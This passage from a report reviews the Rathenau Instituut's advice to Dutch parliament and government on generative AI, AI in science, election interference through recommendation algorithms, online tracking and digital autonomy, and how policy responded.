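The Rathenau Instituut also wanted the government to make existing law future-proof. The GDPR gives extra protection to data about someone's health or political opinions, but not to data about mood, which a chatbot can infer from how a person writes. The institute suggested extending this protection to data about mood, speech, the face and the body. It asked politicians to choose between a copyright law that suits AI developers and one that protects artists and writers. It also asked that regulators get enough money and expertise to enforce existing rules.

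Legal protection for data about people's moods has improved since the scan. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Members of the European Parliament had already proposed such a ban before the scan appeared. Outside those settings, the GDPR still treats mood as ordinary personal data.

The third course was to invest in international policy, since most developers are foreign companies. By the parliamentary year 2025–2026, the government was working on an international AI strategy to make its existing efforts more coherent, according to a letter it sent to the Tweede Kamer. The institute had also thought the Council of Europe's convention on AI could have worldwide effects if it covered private companies. The final text lets each country choose between applying the convention's duties to companies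 and taking other measures.

For the fourth course of action, an agenda for socially responsible generative AI, the institute advised public investment in alternative technology and close monitoring in each sector. Its main Dutch example was GPT-NL, a language model for science, government and public services, to which the economic affairs ministry had allocated €13.5 million. GPT-NL was already public a month before the scan, so it did not result from the institute's advice. Monitoring by sector is not yet fully in place. The Rathenau Instituut (2026) reported that a meeting about AI in science in March 2026 included a call for a vision for the whole sector, and that participants thought the education ministry could take the initiative.

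The institute largely took up the fifth course itself, which was public debate on whether generative AI is desirable. In the scan it announced a programme of citizen dialogues, which runs from 2025 to 2027. According to van Trigt (2026), in *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (Citizen Dialogues Show Unease about the Digital Future), project leader Willemine Willems took stock in September 2026 and found "a lot of unease and resistance". This is the only course for which the link between proposal and result is certain, because the institute was responsible for both.

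### The government's vision of January 2024

A month after the Dutch edition of the scan, the cabinet set out its own position in *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands*. The House had asked for a vision in April 2023, so the cabinet would have written one even without the scan.

The cabinet opens by calling AI a "systems technology" that affects every part of society and all government policy. It took this idea from *Mission AI* (2021), a report by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR). The report compared AI with electricity and the combustion engine, which took decades to come into wide use and changed society in ways that nobody could fully foresee. The WRR gave government five tasks: to correct false ideas about AI, make it work in practice, involve the public, regulate it and strengthen the country's international position.

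The institute had used the WRR's work too. It interviewed Haroon Sheikh, lead author of *Mission AI*, and credited the WRR with the idea of "AI diplomacy". The scan and the vision may therefore agree in places because both followed the WRR.

The Dutch government's vision cites the institute's scan at least nine times, mostly on risks such as the loss of skills, the political influence of technology companies and what a chatbot can infer about its users. The main text also mentions that the institute stressed the need for regulators to have enough capacity. The institute had reported an estimate that a chat of 20 to 50 replies takes about 500 millilitres of cooling water, but the English version of the vision mistakenly gives this as 50 milligrams, while keeping the comparison to a bottle of water.

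Other similarities are less explicit. The cabinet organises its chapter on opportunities around three of the scan's four roles, without mentioning the institute there. It leaves out the experience role, although it worries elsewhere that automated contact could make people lonely. Three of its four principles resemble the institute's risk themes: generative AI should be safe, fair, and good for human welfare and autonomy. The two documents differ most on the remaining principle, that generative AI should contribute to sustainability and prosperity.

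The Dutch government was more confident in existing policy than the institute was. It considered policies for older forms of AI "largely appropriate" for generative AI as well. A few pages later, however, it acknowledged that these policies might not cover every risk and cited the institute's warning on this point.

### The case for using it

The institute presented its findings in *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use*. Linda Kool, the institute's research coordinator, argued that new policies would take time to work, and that until then every citizen and organisation had to ask whether they could use the technology responsibly. The text openly recommends measures to politicians, despite the 2017 evaluators' advice.

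The Dutch government wanted people to experiment responsibly with generative AI. It could take over paperwork in hospitals, put official information into simpler language and help small companies with legal or financial analysis they could not otherwise afford. It might also speed up the search for new drugs and battery materials. In a country short of workers, the cabinet saw higher productivity as a way to keep services running. It also cited early evidence that AI helps less experienced staff catch up with their colleagues, which the institute had also reported.

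The cabinet's most interesting argument is that generative AI might learn to make far fewer mistakes than people do, and that it could then be wrong to leave a task to a person. The institute mostly asked whether AI was good enough for hospitals or the battlefield, and gave less attention to how often people make mistakes without it. Restraint can also do harm, for example when a doctor misses a diagnosis that AI might have caught.

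The cabinet's case is weaker on energy use. It wrote that generative AI's possible contribution to sustainability offsets concerns about the energy it uses, but it gave only examples, such as software that monitors ships' emissions, and did not compare the energy saved with the energy used.

### Virtual worlds and brain data

The institute had also used the scan format in 2023 to study immersive technologies, such as virtual reality, which places people in a virtual world, and augmented reality, which adds digital images to the real one. That study already discussed "neurorights", which would protect people's thoughts and brain activity.

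The Rathenau Instituut returned to the subject in its scan on generative AI. Neuroscientists had used AI to reconstruct from brain scans the images that a person was looking at or thinking of, although each model worked only for the person they had trained it on. The institute asked how the law could protect mental privacy if the technique improved, and whether the GDPR and the AI Act would be enough.

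In its neurotechnology scan of February 2025, the institute answered this question by calling for European protection of brain data, a call it repeated at the Council of Europe that November. There is a good case for acting early here, because companies are only beginning to sell neurotechnology to consumers.

### AI in science

In 2023 the institute warned that universities could not afford to train advanced models and would come to depend on technology companies. Between June 2025 and October 2026 it studied AI in science more closely. According to EPTA's *AI and Science*, the project examined how AI changes the nature of scientific knowledge, what this requires of quality control and which skills scientists will need.

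For one part of the project, researchers interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists at Dutch universities. The Rathenau Instituut published the results on 8 October 2026, and they fit the earlier warning. The scientists mainly used commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and often paid for the subscriptions themselves. They used AI in almost every phase of their work, from exploring the literature and testing ideas to writing code and polishing articles. Some trusted a model to find errors in the logic or calculations of papers they were reviewing. A few were experimenting with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

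Many of the scientists interviewed knew the risks of using AI but had practical reasons to do so. Scientists have to publish and review many articles, and AI saves them time, though it also makes articles easier to produce and so increases the number to review. Some worked in small fields where a few groups compete to make the next breakthrough, and hoped that AI would help them make it. With so few close colleagues, they also found a chatbot useful for talking through problems. The ten interviews help explain why scientists use AI, but they are too few to show how common these motives are.

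In June 2026 a group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration. The Rathenau Instituut describes it as a warning that AI puts the core values of mathematics under pressure, because mathematics is about human understanding. Computer-checked proofs illustrate this concern, because mathematicians can be sure that such a proof is correct before anyone has understood it.

The institute warned that misuse of AI undermines the reliability of science and people's trust in it, and said that guidelines were urgently needed (Ad Valvas, *Rathenau Institute warns against irresponsible use of AI in science*, 2026). Its final report, *Regie over AI in de wetenschap* (Control over AI in Science), followed in the autumn of 2026 and deals with choices that guidelines cannot settle.

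The researchers worked with "desired futures", descriptions of what science could look like in 2040. In introducing them, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) noted that people in Dutch science were paying much attention to current uses of generative AI and less to the longer term. The Rathenau Instituut's discussion paper *Beleidsinterventies voor wenselijke inzet van GenAI in het wetenschapssysteem van de toekomst* (2026) (Policy Interventions for Desirable Use of Generative AI in the Science System of the Future) proposed working back from each desired future to the policies it would need, and participants did this at a meeting on 31 March 2026. This method shows what people would have to give up for the future they prefer, but not which future is likely or how many scientists want it.

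Monterie (2026) reported in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* (Deep Division over Generative AI in Science) that the experts were sharply divided. One end of the range is a future in which scientists make only limited use of AI and the law bans irresponsible use of generative AI. The arguments for caution include the technology's energy use, dependence on its suppliers, the exploitation of workers, and doubts about whether other researchers can trust and retrace the results.

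At the other end, science reorganises itself around AI. Supporters expect faster and richer research. Participants who worked out this future wanted publishers to build a system with two layers, one for communication between researchers and one for communication between AI models. The order of authors on an article would lose its meaning, and researchers would get recognition in other ways. Funders would shift from paying mainly for people and projects to paying for building and maintaining data, infrastructure and models, according to the Rathenau Instituut.

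The two sides also disagree about broader questions, such as whether science should speed up or slow down and how closely it should work with companies. The institute named seven areas that need decisions: research integrity, training, publishing, funding, recognition for researchers, relations with society and business, and digital infrastructure. Careers, funding and publishing were under strain before generative AI arrived, so the institute thought rules for AI alone would not be enough. It urged administrators and policymakers to choose soon, while they still had options, as Monterie reported.

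## Studies for parliament on tracking, elections and digital dependence

Before the House had a permanent committee for digital policy, it set up a temporary committee on the digital future to work out what role parliament should play. Its members spoke with municipalities, regulators, companies, scientists and the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager. According to the committee's 2020 report to the House, researchers from the institute, Utrecht University and Radboud University helped them review how the House had dealt with digitalisation and how other parliaments did so.

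A standing Digital Affairs Committee followed, and by February 2022 it was holding round tables. Crediting the institute with the committee's existence would overstate its role. The institute contributed to the research behind this change, but so did two universities, and the members drew their own conclusions.

The institute spoke at the round table on social media on 10 February 2022. Its *Position paper Rondetafelgesprek inzake de rol van social mediaplatformen* (2022) (Position Paper for the Round Table on the Role of Social Media Platforms) drew on *Online ontspoord* (Derailed Online), the institute's 2021 study of harmful behaviour on the internet. The study found that mechanisms built into social media can inspire, facilitate and amplify such behaviour. Three years after the round table, the committee asked about one of these mechanisms.

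### The request on algorithms and elections

In 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a round of the presidential election, partly because of a campaign on TikTok. The Digital Affairs Committee cited this case on 10 September 2025, when it proposed a study of recommendation algorithms, the systems that select and rank what people see on social media. It wanted to know how these algorithms work, how someone could use them to make a candidate or an issue more visible, what the law already did about this and what more was needed. The committee asked for a short report before the municipal elections of March 2026.

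The presidium put the proposal to the members on 24 September in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van het Presidium* (2025) (Letter from the Presidium), and the House agreed on 30 September. The minutes, in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming brief Verzoek aan het Rathenau Instituut inzake een onderzoek naar algoritmen* (2025) (Vote on the Request to the Rathenau Instituut for Research into Algorithms), contain only the chair's proposal and the decision.

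The House paid nothing for the study, because the institute works for parliament free of charge when a request fits its legal task, work programme and capacity. This request fitted very well, since the institute's researchers had already started a larger project on recommendation algorithms in Dutch elections. The request gave them a deadline and a group of politicians who had said they wanted the answer.

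### How an algorithm can favour a candidate

*Scrolling towards the ballot box* (*Scrollend naar de stembus* in Dutch) reports that many large platforms have ranked posts by expected engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and viewing time, since 2016 (Ex, van Eeden and colleagues, 2026). People who react to posts stay on the platform longer, which brings in more advertising revenue.

A foreign government that wants a candidate to look popular can have hundreds of fake accounts post similar messages with the same hashtags, and like and share each other's posts. The platform's algorithm counts this as engagement and shows the posts to more people. If the posts are inflammatory, some real users will react too, and the posts spread further. The government can also pay influencers, who already have an audience.

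Ex and colleagues define interference narrowly. A foreign state must be behind it, directly or through others, and it must mislead people about who is involved or how popular something is. A Dutch party that used the same tricks would fall outside the study, although the algorithm would treat its posts the same way.

They also define amplification as the change in how content spreads under one algorithm compared with another, while users behave the same. There is no neutral ranking to measure against, because even a feed that shows the newest posts first favours people who post often. To prove that a platform boosted a candidate, a researcher would need to know what the same users would have seen under a different ranking, and usually only the platform can make this comparison at scale.

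The researchers did not run tests of this kind. They reviewed academic and legal literature, journalism, reports and court records, put written questions to platforms, interviewed officials and held a session with experts. They did not study how interference affects election results. Their evidence shows that recommendation algorithms offer many openings for interference, but not how much of it took place in the Netherlands.

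### The missing data

The House election took place on 29 October 2025. The institute sent its first findings in November in a Message to Parliament, *Verkiezingsdata onder democratische controle* (Election Data under Democratic Control, 2025). Journalists and campaigners had found some suspicious material. The newspaper NRC reported that TikTok's algorithm was amplifying extremist livestreams, and the organisation Justice for Prosperity wrote about automated accounts that might be steering the debate. Some of the material was domestic. The weekly De Groene Amsterdammer linked hateful AI-generated images in Facebook groups to the parliamentary group of the PVV, a Dutch party.

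Outsiders can't easily tell whether a hundred accounts repeating a slogan are a foreign operation, a domestic one or a hundred keen voters. The platforms can judge this better because they can see networks of automated accounts and trace the people behind them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, lets researchers request non-public data, but the detailed rules for doing so only took effect on 29 October, the day of the election.

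The institute therefore focused on the platforms' own post-election evaluations, which European Commission guidelines from March 2024 encourage the largest platforms to publish. A platform that doesn't follow the guidelines has to show that its own measures work equally well. Meta had published evaluations after the 2024 European and French elections, but not after the German and Polish ones. TikTok had published one only after the Romanian presidential election, and the other large platforms had published none.

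The Rathenau Instituut gave the House four options. Members could have the interior minister ask the platforms to publish their evaluations, or invite the platforms to share them with the House directly. They could also ask the cabinet how effective the platforms' measures had been, and how well the DSA was protecting elections, including how the Commission was enforcing it.

On 12 December the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch regulator that helps the Commission enforce the DSA, asked the platforms for an internal evaluation rather than a published one. The interior minister, Rijkaart, reported this to the House on 9 January 2026 and announced regular talks with the platforms, but did not promise to ask them to publish anything. The ACM made its request a few weeks after the institute's paper came out, but the Commission's guidelines, which the ACM already knew, may just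 as well have prompted it.

Rijkaart also judged that fake accounts, deepfakes and disinformation had had a limited effect on the result. Five days later Tijs van den Brink, a Christian Democrat, challenged this in the House committee on home affairs, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026) (Report of a Committee Debate). The minister had admitted that the government's view of foreign states' activities was incomplete by definition, so van den Brink asked how the minister could know that the impact was limited. This was also the institute's point, though van den Brink did not mention the institute. He wanted consequences for platforms that repeatedly failed to remove foreign fake accounts.

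### The report and the cabinet's reply

The full report came out on 11 March 2026, a week before the municipal elections. That timing met the committee's deadline but left almost no time to act on the report before the vote.

Ex and colleagues recommended combining three courses of action. Platforms should change their design, for instance by relying less on engagement. Regulators, researchers and journalists should get better access to data, and an independent body should look for interference. Society should become more resilient through clearer electoral procedures, independent journalism and media literacy. In a paper for a House round table that month, the Rathenau Instituut repeated experts' complaint that platforms did not seem to be taking even simple measures such as removing fake accounts.

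The cabinet replied on 1 June in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) (Letter from the State Secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate). The cabinet is setting up an organisation to detect foreign manipulation of information, and noted that the institute's recommendation fitted this plan. Rijkaart had told the House in January that work on detection was under way, so the report supported the plan rather than prompting it. A pilot began with the March elections and will run until at least the provincial elections of March 2027.

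The cabinet is also having researchers study "bridging" algorithms, which recommend posts that build trust between groups with different views. It will use the results when the EU reviews the DSA in 2027. It agreed to ask platforms which interventions they had considered or tested and why they made their choices, but it did not promise to publish the answers. The institute's influence is clearest on a smaller matter, the cabinet's plans for digital skills. The institute had found that users often do not know about the legal means they already have to protect their rights on platforms, and the cabinet promised to use this finding in new measures in 2027.

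In a single reply to four reports, the cabinet wrote that the studies by the institute, the University of Amsterdam and the Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory, which had monitored the campaign, broadly agreed that the election had been free and fair. The institute had made no such finding, as Ex and colleagues had not set out to judge whether the election was free and fair.

The coalition agreement of January 2026 announced action against "addictive, polarising and anti-democratic" algorithms, and the governing parties had a ban in mind. In June the Rathenau Instituut advised the House to regulate the design of the algorithms instead, since a ban could conflict with freedom of expression. Design rules are easier to defend, but they still raise concerns about freedom of expression, because a government that makes platforms favour bridging posts also influences what people read.

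### Misinformation and trust

The election study is about how misleading content reaches people. The institute had been more cautious about whether such content changes what they think. *Online vertrouwen* (Online Trust), its April 2025 review of 175 articles on misinformation on social media and trust in science, found the link between the two to be less clear than people often assume.

The institute's 2025 survey of trust in science found that this trust had risen in recent years, while trust in institutions such as politics and the courts had fallen. But the group with low trust in science had also grown. Misinformation may have affected that group, but a survey of trust cannot show whether it did.

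The institute used this research in *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* (Towards a Better Digital Netherlands), a 2026 note to the new cabinet of Rob Jetten. People's background, experiences and trust in institutions affect whether they believe misleading claims. Alarming warnings about disinformation can backfire by making people distrust everything they read online. The institute therefore recommended restoring trust in institutions, above all in politics, and investing in independent journalism.

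This advice is hard to follow in the week before an election. Dutch News' *Beware the trolls, institute tells government as elections near* (2026) covered the election study with a warning about foreign troll armies, in the tone that the institute thought could do harm.

### The price of free internet

Advertising is also why companies track people online. The Senate had asked the cabinet for research on the sharing of personal data online, and the House had asked the institute how online tracking works and how it affects public values. *De prijs van gratis internet* (The Price of Free Internet), published in June 2025, responded to both requests.

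Many websites and apps contain code from other companies that records what a visitor reads, clicks on or buys. Those companies combine a visitor's records from many sites into a profile, and advertisers pay to reach people whose profiles suit them. Chatbots have made more intimate data available. The Rathenau Instituut cites Mozilla Foundation research which found that romantic chatbots placed an average of 2,600 trackers in the first minute of a chat.

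The institute saw risks for society as well as for the people companies track. Foreign parties that collect data on large numbers of Dutch people could threaten national security, and political campaigns can use profiles to target voters.

The institute proposed two other ways to fund the internet. One is contextual advertising, which matches advertisements to the page, so that everyone who reads an article about marathons sees one for running shoes. The other is to have users pay for services, though this would be harder on people with little money. The institute did not expect either to replace tracking while advertisers, websites, apps and the firms between them all profit from the data. It therefore thought they would have to be combined with European restrictions on tracking or personalised advertising, or a ban, measures the Dutch parliament cannot introduce alone.

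Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible for digitalisation, replied on 19 December 2025. According to the Rathenau Instituut, he acknowledged its warning that recent laws might not be enough and promised to take the concerns seriously. That promise does not commit the cabinet to any measure.

Political opinion had also shifted towards fewer rules. The Jetten cabinet wants to help simplify the GDPR, and supporters of deregulation argue that lighter rules would strengthen European companies. The institute answered that restricting tracking could itself simplify the law. This is plausible, since much of the law's complexity comes from regulating a trade that a ban would end.

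### Dependence beyond the cloud

Digital autonomy is the ability of a government, sector or society to choose and control the digital services it depends on. In 2025 Dutch politicians mostly discussed it in connection with the government's use of American cloud services, which store data and run software on the supplier's computers. In three publications that July, the institute argued that the problem was much wider. Schools, hospitals, universities and newsrooms also depend on a few companies for search engines, social media, laptops and, increasingly, generative AI.

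The immediate risks include a single supplier's failure, which can stop many services at once. American law can also give the US government access to data, and a foreign government can cut off a service. After the United States threatened to deny the International Criminal Court in The Hague access to Microsoft, the court felt forced to switch to another supplier. The institute was also concerned that teachers, officials and journalists are gradually losing control over how they work because software makes more of the choices.

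It applied this analysis to the cabinet's new national digitalisation strategy before a House debate on 29 September 2025. The strategy aimed, among other things, to improve the citizen's "customer journey" through government services. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Van ‘klantreis’ naar mensenrechten* (From 'Customer Journey' to Human Rights), the institute objected that citizens are more than customers, and gave the House five recommendations:

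- make the state secretary give priority to fundamental and human rights;
- debate a fundamental reform of digital infrastructure and the business models behind it;
- have the government examine the social effects of new technology early and set limits;
- protect rights when the EU makes or changes digital laws;
- reduce dependence in all public sectors and at every layer of technology, with regular reports on progress.

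The institute also pointed to a contradiction in the strategy. The cabinet wanted to speed up AI and to depend less on large technology companies, but most of the widely used AI systems belong to the same companies that supply cloud services. If the government bought more AI before good alternatives existed, it would become more dependent.

By the spring of 2026, the tax office, customs and the benefits agency had decided to move to Microsoft 365. The trade publication Computable reported that no European alternative was available. The research organisation TNO had found a sharp rise in the government's use of generative AI, much of it based on American models. The Rathenau Instituut's *Digitale infrastructuur en autonomie* (2026) (Digital Infrastructure and Autonomy), written for a debate on 8 April, listed the House itself among the bodies that were moving their data to an American cloud.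 The institute's board had also found weaknesses in the institute's own IT in 2025 and decided to discuss them with the KNAW.

The institute made three recommendations for the April debate. One was to get a better overview of dependencies, including planned takeovers and contracts, so that the House would no longer be taken by surprise. Another was to use procurement law to give other suppliers a fair chance. Experts disagree about how far the law allows this. Some think the current rules allow much more than is being done, while others fear that broader criteria would soon amount to illegal favouritism towards European companies. The institute did not resolve this disagreement, but suggested questions that members could put to the cabinet.

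The third recommendation was to listen to more than business when making AI policy, and to avoid new concentrations of power, including European ones. Two reports that had shaped the coalition's plans took companies as their starting point. Business has a serious case, because companies that adopt AI late may lose ground to foreign competitors, and the cabinet hopes that AI will also help with problems such as pressure on healthcare. A public body that must pay out benefits every month also has good reason to choose software that works now. The practical list of alternatives that the institute proposed would help such a body only if the alternatives were good enough.

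Government policy has moved in the institute's direction, though much of this is due to geopolitics. The cabinet already had an agenda for digital autonomy in 2023, and the Rathenau Instituut itself attributes the new urgency partly to Donald Trump's second presidency. The institute still saw two obstacles. The government had not chosen a goal, such as European technology giants, public infrastructure or stricter terms for American suppliers, and its purchasing departments were not following its policy.

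One measure does closely match the institute's suggestion that the government communicate less through big technology companies' platforms. In June, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat reported that the government was investing in Mastodon, a social network without a central owner. The ministry did not attribute this investment to the institute.

### What citizens say

The institute's dialogue programme on the digital future lets members of the public discuss such choices. Its questions include whether a digital judge would be desirable and how people can avoid getting stuck in their own bubble online. In 2025 the institute held two citizen panels on digitalisation and democracy, one for people from North Holland and Utrecht and one for people from Friesland and Flevoland. Fifty people came to the second, held in November in the Frisian town of Lemmer. The institute also holds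 sessions at schools, community centres and interest groups, which can reach people who would not sign up for a panel.

In another part of the programme, the institute spoke with about 230 people about relationships and AI companions, including chatbot therapists. Many participants thought social media had already harmed relationships and expected AI companions to make this worse. They felt that a machine can only pretend to care, and feared that people would hand over much of their social life to AI. They wanted regulation, but also wanted the government to deal with the loneliness that makes such chatbots attractive. They wanted apps for mental health and grief to be tested to see whether they work, and to be supervised by professionals instead of sold commercially.

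These reasons help explain the "unease and resistance" that van Trigt reported, but they do not show how common such feelings are. People who give up a Saturday to discuss democracy are not a random sample, and even a random sample of fifty would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The 230 participants are a larger group, but the institute's summary does not separate people who use AI companions from people who have only heard of them, though someone who has found comfort in a chatbot might see the matter differently.

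The cabinet is now organising its own dialogues. Between 2026 and 2028 the economic affairs ministry is running online discussions about AI, online norms and public space on the internet. It uses Polis, a tool that lets participants vote on each other's statements. This can involve far more people than a meeting in a hall in Lemmer, although the participants are also self-selected.
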